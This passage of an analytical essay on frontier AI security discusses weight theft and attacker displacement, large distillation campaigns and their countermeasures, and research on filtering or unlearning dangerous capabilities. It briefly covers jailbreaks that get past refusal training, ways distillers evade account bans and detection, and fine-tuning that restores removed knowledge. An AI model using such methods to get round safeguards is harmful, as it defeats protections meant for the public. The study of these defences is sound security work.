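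The August report says Anthropic's protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to rud.is's summary, sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws are out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed to stop them. It calls the protections ASL-3, a label from its own scale that does not correspond exactly to RAND's SL3.

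Excluding insiders may partly explain the disputed rating, because RAND's third grade of attacker covers insider threats as well as crime syndicates. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy counted people as sophisticated insiders if they had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. These people have the best opportunity to steal the weights. Their number depends on whether the definition covers employees of the cloud companies that run the machines, which Anthropic and its critics have disagreed about.

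In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its key workflows and infrastructure as they would look under "extreme security practices". A prototype can show which tasks would become impractically slow, but it does not protect the weights of a model already in use.

A developer that pays for SL4 alone bears costs that its competitors avoid. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compares four ways to raise standards in AI. In the researchers' judgement, only rules enforced by the government would defend against states, though they expected these rules to cost the industry most. They judged that federal purchasing conditions, industry certification and voluntary cooperation would all ask less of companies or reach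 fewer of them. Their reasoning matches the evidence from cars, where how widely a protective measure was used mattered as much as its quality.

### Other ways into the same company

A determined thief can get around a hardened network by approaching employees or going through a supplier. He can also give up on the weights and take the knowledge that went into making them.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation that describes a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for jobs that involve watching its own staff for risks. Before its stock-market listing in November, the company warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and that states or competitors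 might put pressure on employees after they joined.

These cases don't prove displacement. Spies have always approached people, and nobody has compared such approaches before and after a developer hardened its network. The cases fit what rational choice theory predicts, but they would also fit a general rise in spying on AI companies.

If attackers turn to coercing employees, the displacement may be malign, meaning that the new attacks do more harm than the ones they replace, though a developer cannot count threats that its staff never report.

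Another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), covers the third route. It extends the weights framework to the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. It lists 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and its five "insight security levels" match the same five grades of attacker.

Algorithmic know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view. Limits on outgoing data do not stop a leak of a few sentences. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence routes as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs.

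Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people and few machines hold all of it. The lower levels mostly extend good company practice, and the third adds formal classification, separated networks and checks on insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The authors think some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation. They also expect security to conflict with research more sharply than it does for weights, because protecting ideas restricts how colleagues talk to each other.

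"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who stole two years' worth of secret improvements, but not the weights, could in principle train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing power (2^(24/8) = 8). The true gain would be smaller, since developers publish many of their methods or discover them independently. The thief would also still need data, chips, engineers and months of training, whereas someone with stolen weights can start at once. Displacement from stealing weights to stealing ideas therefore takes the thief more time and money, which benefits the developer at least for a while. The benefit may not last, because the thief can also use the ideas in later models, while stolen weights go out of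 date.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights, if it judges the weights to be in more danger. This is sensible if attackers' preferences are fixed, but research on displacement suggests they are not, because hardening the weights makes the insights the easier target. A developer should therefore expect some of the attackers' effort to shift to its insights, and account for that when deciding whether the second level is enough for them.

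Displacement can also make theft of the weights more likely. In its August report, Anthropic says it expects theft to become more attractive as developers close other ways of getting at a model's abilities. According to rud.is, its three examples are stricter identity checks on customers, limits on arrangements under which the company keeps no record of a customer's requests, and defences against distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs. Each makes it harder to use the model without safeguards, so stealing a copy becomes relatively more worthwhile. Anthropic has published no data to test this forecast, but developers rarely name displacement as a drawback of their own security measures.

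### Whether states behave like thieves

Most of the evidence on blocking opportunities for crime comes from car theft, burglary and bus vandalism. The attackers who most worry frontier developers work for governments, and there are good arguments on both sides about whether this evidence applies to them.

States also choose among targets and weigh the expense and risk of an operation. RAND's grades are based on this assumption. A security service runs many routine operations and a few top-priority ones, which cost up to a hundred times as much. If a developer's defences defeat routine operations, the service has to decide whether the model is worth one of its few large ones. Sometimes it won't be, particularly if a weaker model is available for free. A state that is caught could also lose a source inside the company or a software flaw it was saving for another target.

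The conditions under which blocked crimes disappeared are also absent here. Suicidal despair passes, and a shoplifter's interest in a particular shop is slight. Governments that want advanced AI keep wanting it for years, and they have staff whose whole job is to find another way in. Likewise, airport security did not significantly reduce hijackings by terrorists. The closest evidence in AI concerns companies rather than governments. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report that Chinese developers automatically switch to another access route when an American company blocks one, probably with their government's awareness.

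The small number of offenders further weakens the comparison with ordinary theft. A lock that halves car theft saves thousands of cars, but a developer that halves each state's chance of success can still lose its weights to a single theft. If five states each have an independent 10 per cent chance, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one gets the weights. Halving each state's chance lowers that to 23 per cent, which is a large improvement but still a risk few companies would accept for their most valuable asset.

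Measures up to security level 3 (SL3) should work against criminals, hobbyists and careless partners roughly as the crime studies suggest. For states, the findings on displacement probably transfer better than the findings on deterrence. A developer should expect a state to keep trying, and should judge each measure by whether it would physically stop the theft or make the stolen weights useless, not by whether it would discourage the thief.

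Hardening can still prevent harm even if every state it stops tries something else. In the earlier formula, harm prevented = *R* × (1 − *s* × *h*), a state that always switches has *s* = 1, so the result depends on *h*, the substitute's harm relative to the theft's. A government that has to train its own model from stolen ideas, or distil a weaker one, gains less capability and gains it later. If the substitute does half the harm of a stolen frontier model, security has prevented the other half. Nobody has measured *h* for any of these substitutes, and it may be close to 1 for a state that already has a strong model of its own.

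## Copying a model through its own interface

Distillation lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities through the API, without access to the weights. Developers also routinely distil their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists compressing a large model into a small one and merging several specialised models among the current uses of distillation. Developers' terms of use have long forbidden customers to distil a model to build a competitor.

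### How distillation works

In the original distillation method, published in 2015, a small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) gives to each possible next word. A customer can save the text the teacher writes but cannot use this method, because the API does not reveal the necessary probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains.

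The copier chooses questions in a field where the teacher is strong, such as programming, and sends them through the API. The teacher returns answers and sometimes its reasoning, meaning the intermediate steps it writes out first. The copier discards the poor responses and adjusts the student's weights θ to make the rest as probable as possible, which means minimising

L(θ) = −Σ log p(*s*, *a* | *q*; θ)

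Here *q* is a question, *s* the reasoning steps and *a* the answer, and the sum runs over all the saved exchanges. If the teacher's reasoning is hidden, *s* is omitted and the student has to learn to produce the answer directly from the question.

Most developers then add reinforcement learning. The student attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The teacher can still help by writing problems or grading attempts, but the student has to make the attempts itself, which takes a lot of computing power.

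### What the student learns

According to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), training a student model on a teacher model's reasoning steps passes on much of the teacher's ability and works far better than training on final answers alone. In the same experiments, students still improved substantially in mathematics, science and coding when the teacher's steps were hidden.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more worrying result from the company's own research. Distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the saved exchanges contain little about either. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in showing that distillation is dangerous, so outside replication would be valuable.

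Distillation is less useful for building the most capable models. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by an author at the AI developer Zyphra, which itself distils other models, says the copied data mostly provide a starting point and the big gains come from reinforcement learning. Interconnects adds that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up. This is only a tendency, since a version of Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, once overtook the larger Opus after learning from it.

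Nobody outside the companies knows how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation. ByteDance is one possible comparison for the accused firms. Its founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, 2026). But ByteDance is much richer than most of the accused firms, so a difference between their models would not isolate the effect of the ban.

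### The campaigns of 2024 to 2026

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies reached the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

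Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists a dozen models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, but R1 came out in early 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but then the advisory's dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public.

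OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation attacks in February 2026, according to Lawfare, which gives the size of one attack on Google's Gemini as 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

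By September Anthropic had disrupted campaigns from seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same period, nearly seven times the earlier figure. Some of that growth may reflect better detection.

The newsletter Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. One stage of training Olmo 3, an open American model, used only 20 billion. Interconnects still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies, and it judged DeepSeek's share too small to matter. On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, so the February judgement may not hold for Alibaba.

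Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusation (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). China's embassy had dismissed a similar White House claim in April as "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*). A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue to align Congress and the executive branch behind one policy. Distillation is not illegal and is common outside China (Reuters, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, 2026), though stealing payment cards to pay for it is a crime.

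### Defences and their cost to honest customers

Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers exploited most. Honest students and small companies therefore have to prove more about themselves. The checks are also easy to get round with a stolen identity or a key taken from a real customer. If a distiller uses a customer's key, the developer sees the requests under the customer's name, and a ban cuts off the customer too. Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after American laboratories tightened their controls, according to a congressional report cited by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

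Limits on each account's use can hamper honest customers without stopping a distiller. Alibaba's traffic peaked at 3 million exchanges a day across 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account, one every 100 seconds. An honest programmer running several AI agents could match that. A limit of 100 a day would hamper the programmer, while the distiller could keep up the same traffic with 30,000 accounts, not many more than Anthropic had already found in February.

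The developer can instead look for groups of accounts that act together. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that most deployed defences analyse one account at a time, and that honest coordination can confuse the methods that analyse groups. A class of students doing the same exercise resembles a small distillation campaign. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 groups of similar accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of honest groups. It will flag 95 distiller groups and 999 honest ones, so a developer that bans every flagged group will mostly ban honest customers.

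Hiding or summarising the reasoning affects everyone who uses the model, because customers can no longer check the steps behind an answer and researchers lose material to study. According to Interconnects, Google probably began hiding Gemini's reasoning, which some early academic work had relied on, for fear of distillation. The experiments with hidden reasoning suggest that hiding it makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. In October 2026 researchers reported a flaw affecting OpenAI's hidden reasoning, according to Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026).

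The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, a form of benefit denial. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer pays for worse answers and may never learn why. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes changing the visible reasoning instead. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) aims to avoid any loss of quality for honest users. In a test on image generators, each ordinary user still got high-quality images, but a student model trained on images pooled from 50 accounts did worse. The method is still unproven against real campaigns, which use thousands of accounts and mostly want text and code.

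### Whether distillation is displaced theft

The timing of these campaigns is evidence against displacement, though the evidence on car locks might suggest it. Under displacement, people who wanted the weights would have turned to the API because developers had guarded them. The agencies date the campaigns to late 2024, and ByteDance's ban over distilling rivals' models dates from 2023. Yet in December 2026 reviewers still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third security level, so there was no large earlier improvement in weight security to push people towards distillation.

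Distillation is more likely a substitute for buying restricted chips than for stealing weights. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and describes distillation as a way to offset American restrictions on chip sales. Interconnects similarly describes buying answers from an API as a way to get more computing power. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* instead attributes the practice to a shortage of training data, particularly at independent laboratories. None of these motives depends on how well developers guard their weights.

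Companies also distil models whose weights they could download. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used data generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in training its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. A developer that wants to train its own model on a teacher model's outputs still has to generate them, even if it has the teacher's weights.

Distilling a model and stealing its weights may differ less in price than one would expect. At a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, the 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens in Alibaba's campaign would cost $7.5 million to $19 million, and shared subscriptions or stolen cards would lower the bill. RAND puts a routine operation by a leading state agency at up to $10 million. The two routes differ more in risk and skill, since a distiller needs no spies or unknown software flaws and usually loses only accounts when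 the developer catches it.

Stealing the weights also gives the thief the whole model, though that copy goes out of date. Distillation captures only part of a model's ability but can continue with each new release. Anthropic reports that when it launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company with stolen weights might also distil more, because the stolen model would be an excellent teacher, with no hidden reasoning or account limits.

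There is still some case for displacement. The groups that copy models through the API overlap with those that might steal weights. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds researchers affiliated with China's army and defence industry among those working on evading detection. A government that can get most of what it wants through the API may not bother to steal the weights. If so, the open API is diverting some offenders from theft, which fits Anthropic's expectation that closing it will make theft more attractive.

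Displacement between accounts is much better documented than displacement between stealing weights and distilling. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Card fraudsters did something similar after chip cards arrived, moving to places where a copied magnetic stripe still worked. The evidence suggests, however, that attackers use weight theft and distillation as parallel routes rather than switching from one to the other.

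Better data could settle the matter. For each developer *d* and month *t*, one could estimate

exchanges(*d*, *t*) = α(*d*) + γ(*t*) + β × hardened(*d*, *t*) + λ × new model(*d*, *t*) + error

where "hardened" switches from 0 to 1 when the developer greatly improves its weight security, and "new model" is 1 in the months after a release. α and γ have the same role as in the OxyContin comparison of states, so γ covers trends such as tighter chip controls. Displacement predicts a positive β. Two parallel routes predict a β near zero, and the traffic at MiniMax suggests that λ would be large.

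The developers would have to run the same detector over all their old logs, because otherwise better detection would look like an increase in distillation. They would also have to share the dates of their security upgrades, which they have reason to keep secret. With so few developers, the estimate of β would be imprecise, so evidence about particular offenders would help. A group that failed to break into a network and then began querying the model in bulk through its API would be a clear case of displacement.

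### What weight protection is still worth

As with the other substitutes for theft, protecting the weights prevents only the part of a rival's gain that distillation cannot supply, whether the rival turned to distillation because the weights were out of reach or would have distilled anyway. The rival's reason does affect the developer's planning. If distillation is displaced theft, better weight security will bring more account fraud, and the developer should strengthen the API at the same time.

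Distillation may supply a large part of the gain for a strong laboratory. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that K3 then ranked third on an independent index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Moonshot also had to build and train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing access.

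Distillation alone does little for someone without a laboratory, though they benefit if a company publishes the weights of its distilled model, as Moonshot does. Distillation through an API also can't copy a model that the developer has not put on sale. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Weight protection therefore retains nearly all its value for the strongest models, which laboratories keep to themselves.

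A developer cannot recall stolen weights, but it can interrupt distillation because distillation takes time. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

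## Removing dangerous capabilities from a model

Developers remove dangerous capabilities before any theft, usually during training, so the removal affects every copy of the model, including stolen copies and any the developer publishes.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model may fail to explain how to make a weapon because it refuses to or because it lacks the knowledge. The customer gets an unhelpful reply either way, and the difference shows only when someone tries to get the information anyway.

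Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it when it does. The model still has the underlying knowledge, and customers sometimes reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the refusals. Developers also run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Refusal training and classifiers are both forms of target hardening, and they do little to prevent misuse of a copy that has left the developer's control.

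If a model lacks dangerous knowledge, copies of its weights lack it too. *Deep Ignorance*, a web page from EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, points out that a model with no knowledge of bomb-making would be little use to a bomber even if it never refused a request.

### Filtering the training data

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict an enormous body of text. The most direct way to keep a model from learning a subject is therefore to leave that subject out of the text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's page, tested this on biology relevant to weapons.

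They filtered the documents in two stages, because checking hundreds of millions of documents carefully takes a lot of computing power. A keyword list first flagged every document with at least two suspect terms, and they kept the other 92 per cent or so. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled examples, then read the flagged documents and removed only those that were about the subject. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents.

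O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, against 25 per cent for guessing, so they made a version without the obvious giveaways, in which the models judged each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. They saw no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

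They then simulated an attacker who has the weights and wants to restore the missing knowledge, by training the models further on that subject. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

That is a large improvement on a very low standard. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the text the models were originally trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats that as the amount needed to undo the filter and estimates that the computing would cost under $100 for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to use it. Getting the text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless research data and tests they used cost more than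 $200,000 to produce, and they expect a dangerous collection to require more expertise, though nobody has measured how much. So filtering probably deters amateurs, but a state laboratory could easily afford to undo it.

The filtered models could also use information they had not learned in training if it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no defence the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied text.

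O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may need a lot of help to understand it.

Anthropic has run a similar experiment on its own training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one on all the data and the other without documents that a classifier rated as containing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful knowledge where guessing scores 25 per cent, filtering lowered the score from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They call this a 33 per cent reduction, measured from the guessing level. However, the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and the filtered model kept two thirds of that margin.

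Choosing which training data to remove was difficult. Chen and colleagues found that a large model following written instructions was the best at spotting harmful text in an artificial test set, but the harmful score rose slightly when they added it as a second check on the real training data.

Developers have begun to use filtering, but outsiders learn little about it. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered its open-weight model's training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the big companies could afford such work but are too secretive for anyone to know how much they do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes filtering out other material, including personal data and sexual content, and leaves the detection of individual harms to future work.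 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, but warns of its cost, its errors and its effect on data quality.

Filtering also works against only some kinds of misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for behaviour such as abuse, which a model can produce without special knowledge. A filter might therefore keep a model from helping with a pathogen, but not from writing a threatening letter. Two other teams found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after they filtered out toxic text.

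### Finer filters and larger models

Filtering whole documents out of the training data can miss dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents and remove harmless documents that use alarming words. Models can learn from such passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because small models never learn enough about dangerous subjects for that knowledge to be measured.

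After token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two medical exams. The effect of token filtering grew steadily with model size. Rathi and Radford could still teach the filtered model to refuse medical questions, so a developer can use both removal and refusal training.

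Maiwald and colleagues got a less encouraging result with protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text and help biologists design new proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed almost as good at everything else. But one family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's decline, and some other families showed hardly any decline on one of the tests. Training on the missing sequences restored the ability for at most about $80 of computing. The sequences came from a standard scientific database, whereas weapons text takes experts to assemble.

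All these models are far smaller than frontier models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in *Deep Ignorance*. So far filtering has become more effective as models grow, which is a good sign, but none of the experiments shows whether a frontier model with an excellent grasp of general biology could work out the missing facts.

### Unlearning after training

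A developer has to filter training data before training, and if it finds a mistake afterwards, it must pay to train the model again. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model. RMU, a leading method from 2024, trains the model a little more on two kinds of text. On text about the dangerous subject, it pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern, and on other text it keeps the activity as it was. The model then does badly on the dangerous subject and about as well as before on other subjects.

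Researchers soon found that most of the knowledge remained in the models after unlearning. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites two groups that showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on a few examples could quickly restore it. For circuit breaking, a close relative of unlearning, O'Brien and colleagues' results help to rule out the possibility that models simply relearn the subject. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text made a circuit-broken model's safeguard fail rapidly, but the same text taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. The knowledge must therefore have already been in the circuit-broken model's weights.

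More recent methods try to control where a model stores the knowledge during training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of a network for biology and trained the whole network on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. They switched that part off for a sample of articles on other subjects, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

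They then measured how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the level of one that had never lost its knowledge of biology.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore the subject |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Dropping biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Dropping biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
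| Confining biology to one part and deleting it | 92 million tokens |

Confinement tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved part of the model has specialised, unlabelled text on the subject mostly changes that part too. In a test with Spanish in place of biology, a model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved part was deleted, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The method made training about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient, and the biology model had only 254 million parameters.

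Roland and colleagues add a removable module for each subject. In each layer of the network,

output = Σ *m*(*i*) × *E*(*i*)(input)

where *E*(1) is the core, which is always on, and every other *E*(*i*) is a small module for one subject. The developer sets *m*(*i*) to 1 to switch that module on and to 0 to switch it off. They built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. One training run then gave them a model with any combination of the four, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each version.

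With complete labels, the modules worked about as well as filtering on models of up to 5 billion parameters. With labels on only half the data, they worked much better. The model without a module then knew as much about that module's subject as ordinary training would teach in 60 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for filtering, so both methods left considerable knowledge in the model. Roland and colleagues tested recovery of the removed knowledge with only about half a million tokens, and they expect that someone with much more data could get part of it back.

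A developer that keeps the module still has a target to protect, though a smaller one stored somewhere else. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module was about 6 per cent of the size of the whole. If the same held for a 2-terabyte model, copying a module out over a 1-megabit-per-second connection would take 11 days, while copying the whole model would take 185. A thief could do a lot with the module if the developer had already published the rest of the model.

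The last method distils a model that has gone through unlearning into a fresh one. Hidden knowledge does not show in the original model's outputs, so the new one is unlikely to learn it. Rathi and Radford report that Lee and colleagues did this in 2025 and matched the performance of a model trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, those models had at most 500 million parameters and faced no more than 500 steps of attempted recovery. The method also requires another training run, the expense that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

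### What defenders lose

Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has good uses as well as bad ones. Vaccine makers need much of the virology that weapon makers need, and people who repair software look for the same flaws as people who attack it. The experiments mostly measured how removal affected neighbouring subjects.

| Experiment | Subject removed | Effect on that subject | Measured loss elsewhere |
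|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology close to weapons | Chance level on the harder test | None seen |
| Chen and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Lost a third of its margin over guessing | None significant at the chosen setting |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Around chance on two exams | Slight, in biology |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Moderate and uneven | Almost none |
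| Shilov and colleagues | Biology in Wikipedia | More errors throughout | Equivalent to 5 or 6 per cent of training |

These losses are small, but the last column leaves out the largest one, the loss of the subject itself. A model that can only guess on medical exams is useless to a doctor. The researchers used medicine only as a stand-in, but a model without virology would be just as useless to a virologist.

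A narrower filter affects fewer honest users but leaves more of the dangerous capability in the model. Chen and colleagues found that when they set their filter too strictly, the model mainly lost ordinary chemistry and biology. Shilov and colleagues report that when the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

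Dangerous skills may be harder to separate from useful ones in cybersecurity than in biology. Roland and colleagues concede that no method can cleanly remove a skill that overlaps heavily with one the developer wants to keep. Their security module learned from research papers, and switching it off removed that specialised knowledge. But finding a flaw in a program also draws on ordinary programming, which no company that sells a coding assistant will give up. This suggests, though it does not prove, that removal will do more against biological weapons than against hacking.

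Developers could restore the removed knowledge for people who need it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of the weakness they found by giving trusted users of a closed model access to a database of the missing material, which the model can read in the prompt. A developer that keeps such knowledge in separate modules could switch one on for a vaccine laboratory. Either way, the developer has to decide whom to trust, so part of the problem becomes access restriction.

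### Whether the capability helped anyone

Removing a capability prevents harm only if the capability would have helped someone cause it. Researchers call that help "uplift", meaning how much better people perform with a model than with what they would otherwise use, usually the internet.

The best evidence from a real laboratory is a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to teach themselves five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the example. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers. The other 76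 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

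So AI of that generation did not give novices the skills of a virologist. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit, because so few participants completed the central tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group to complete them. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Some of the AI group's difficulties came from the models' own mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and better models should make fewer such errors. Other obstacles, such as clumsy hands and not recognising a sick cell, depend less on the model. Novices are also getting more practice with AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues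 warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published a co-author's reflections on the trial. Four new frontier models came out during it. The co-author thinks the result justifies somewhat lower estimates of the risk in mid-2025, and wants a new trial about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. It tested only novices, and a team of experts working on something new might gain more or less.

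Results differed for biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also tried. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Most of the AI users said the safeguards gave them little trouble. The study had 57 participants, who knew which group they were in, but that alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

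The two studies used models of the same generation, so their results probably differ because answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same conclusion and still relies on the 2025 trial for laboratory evidence.

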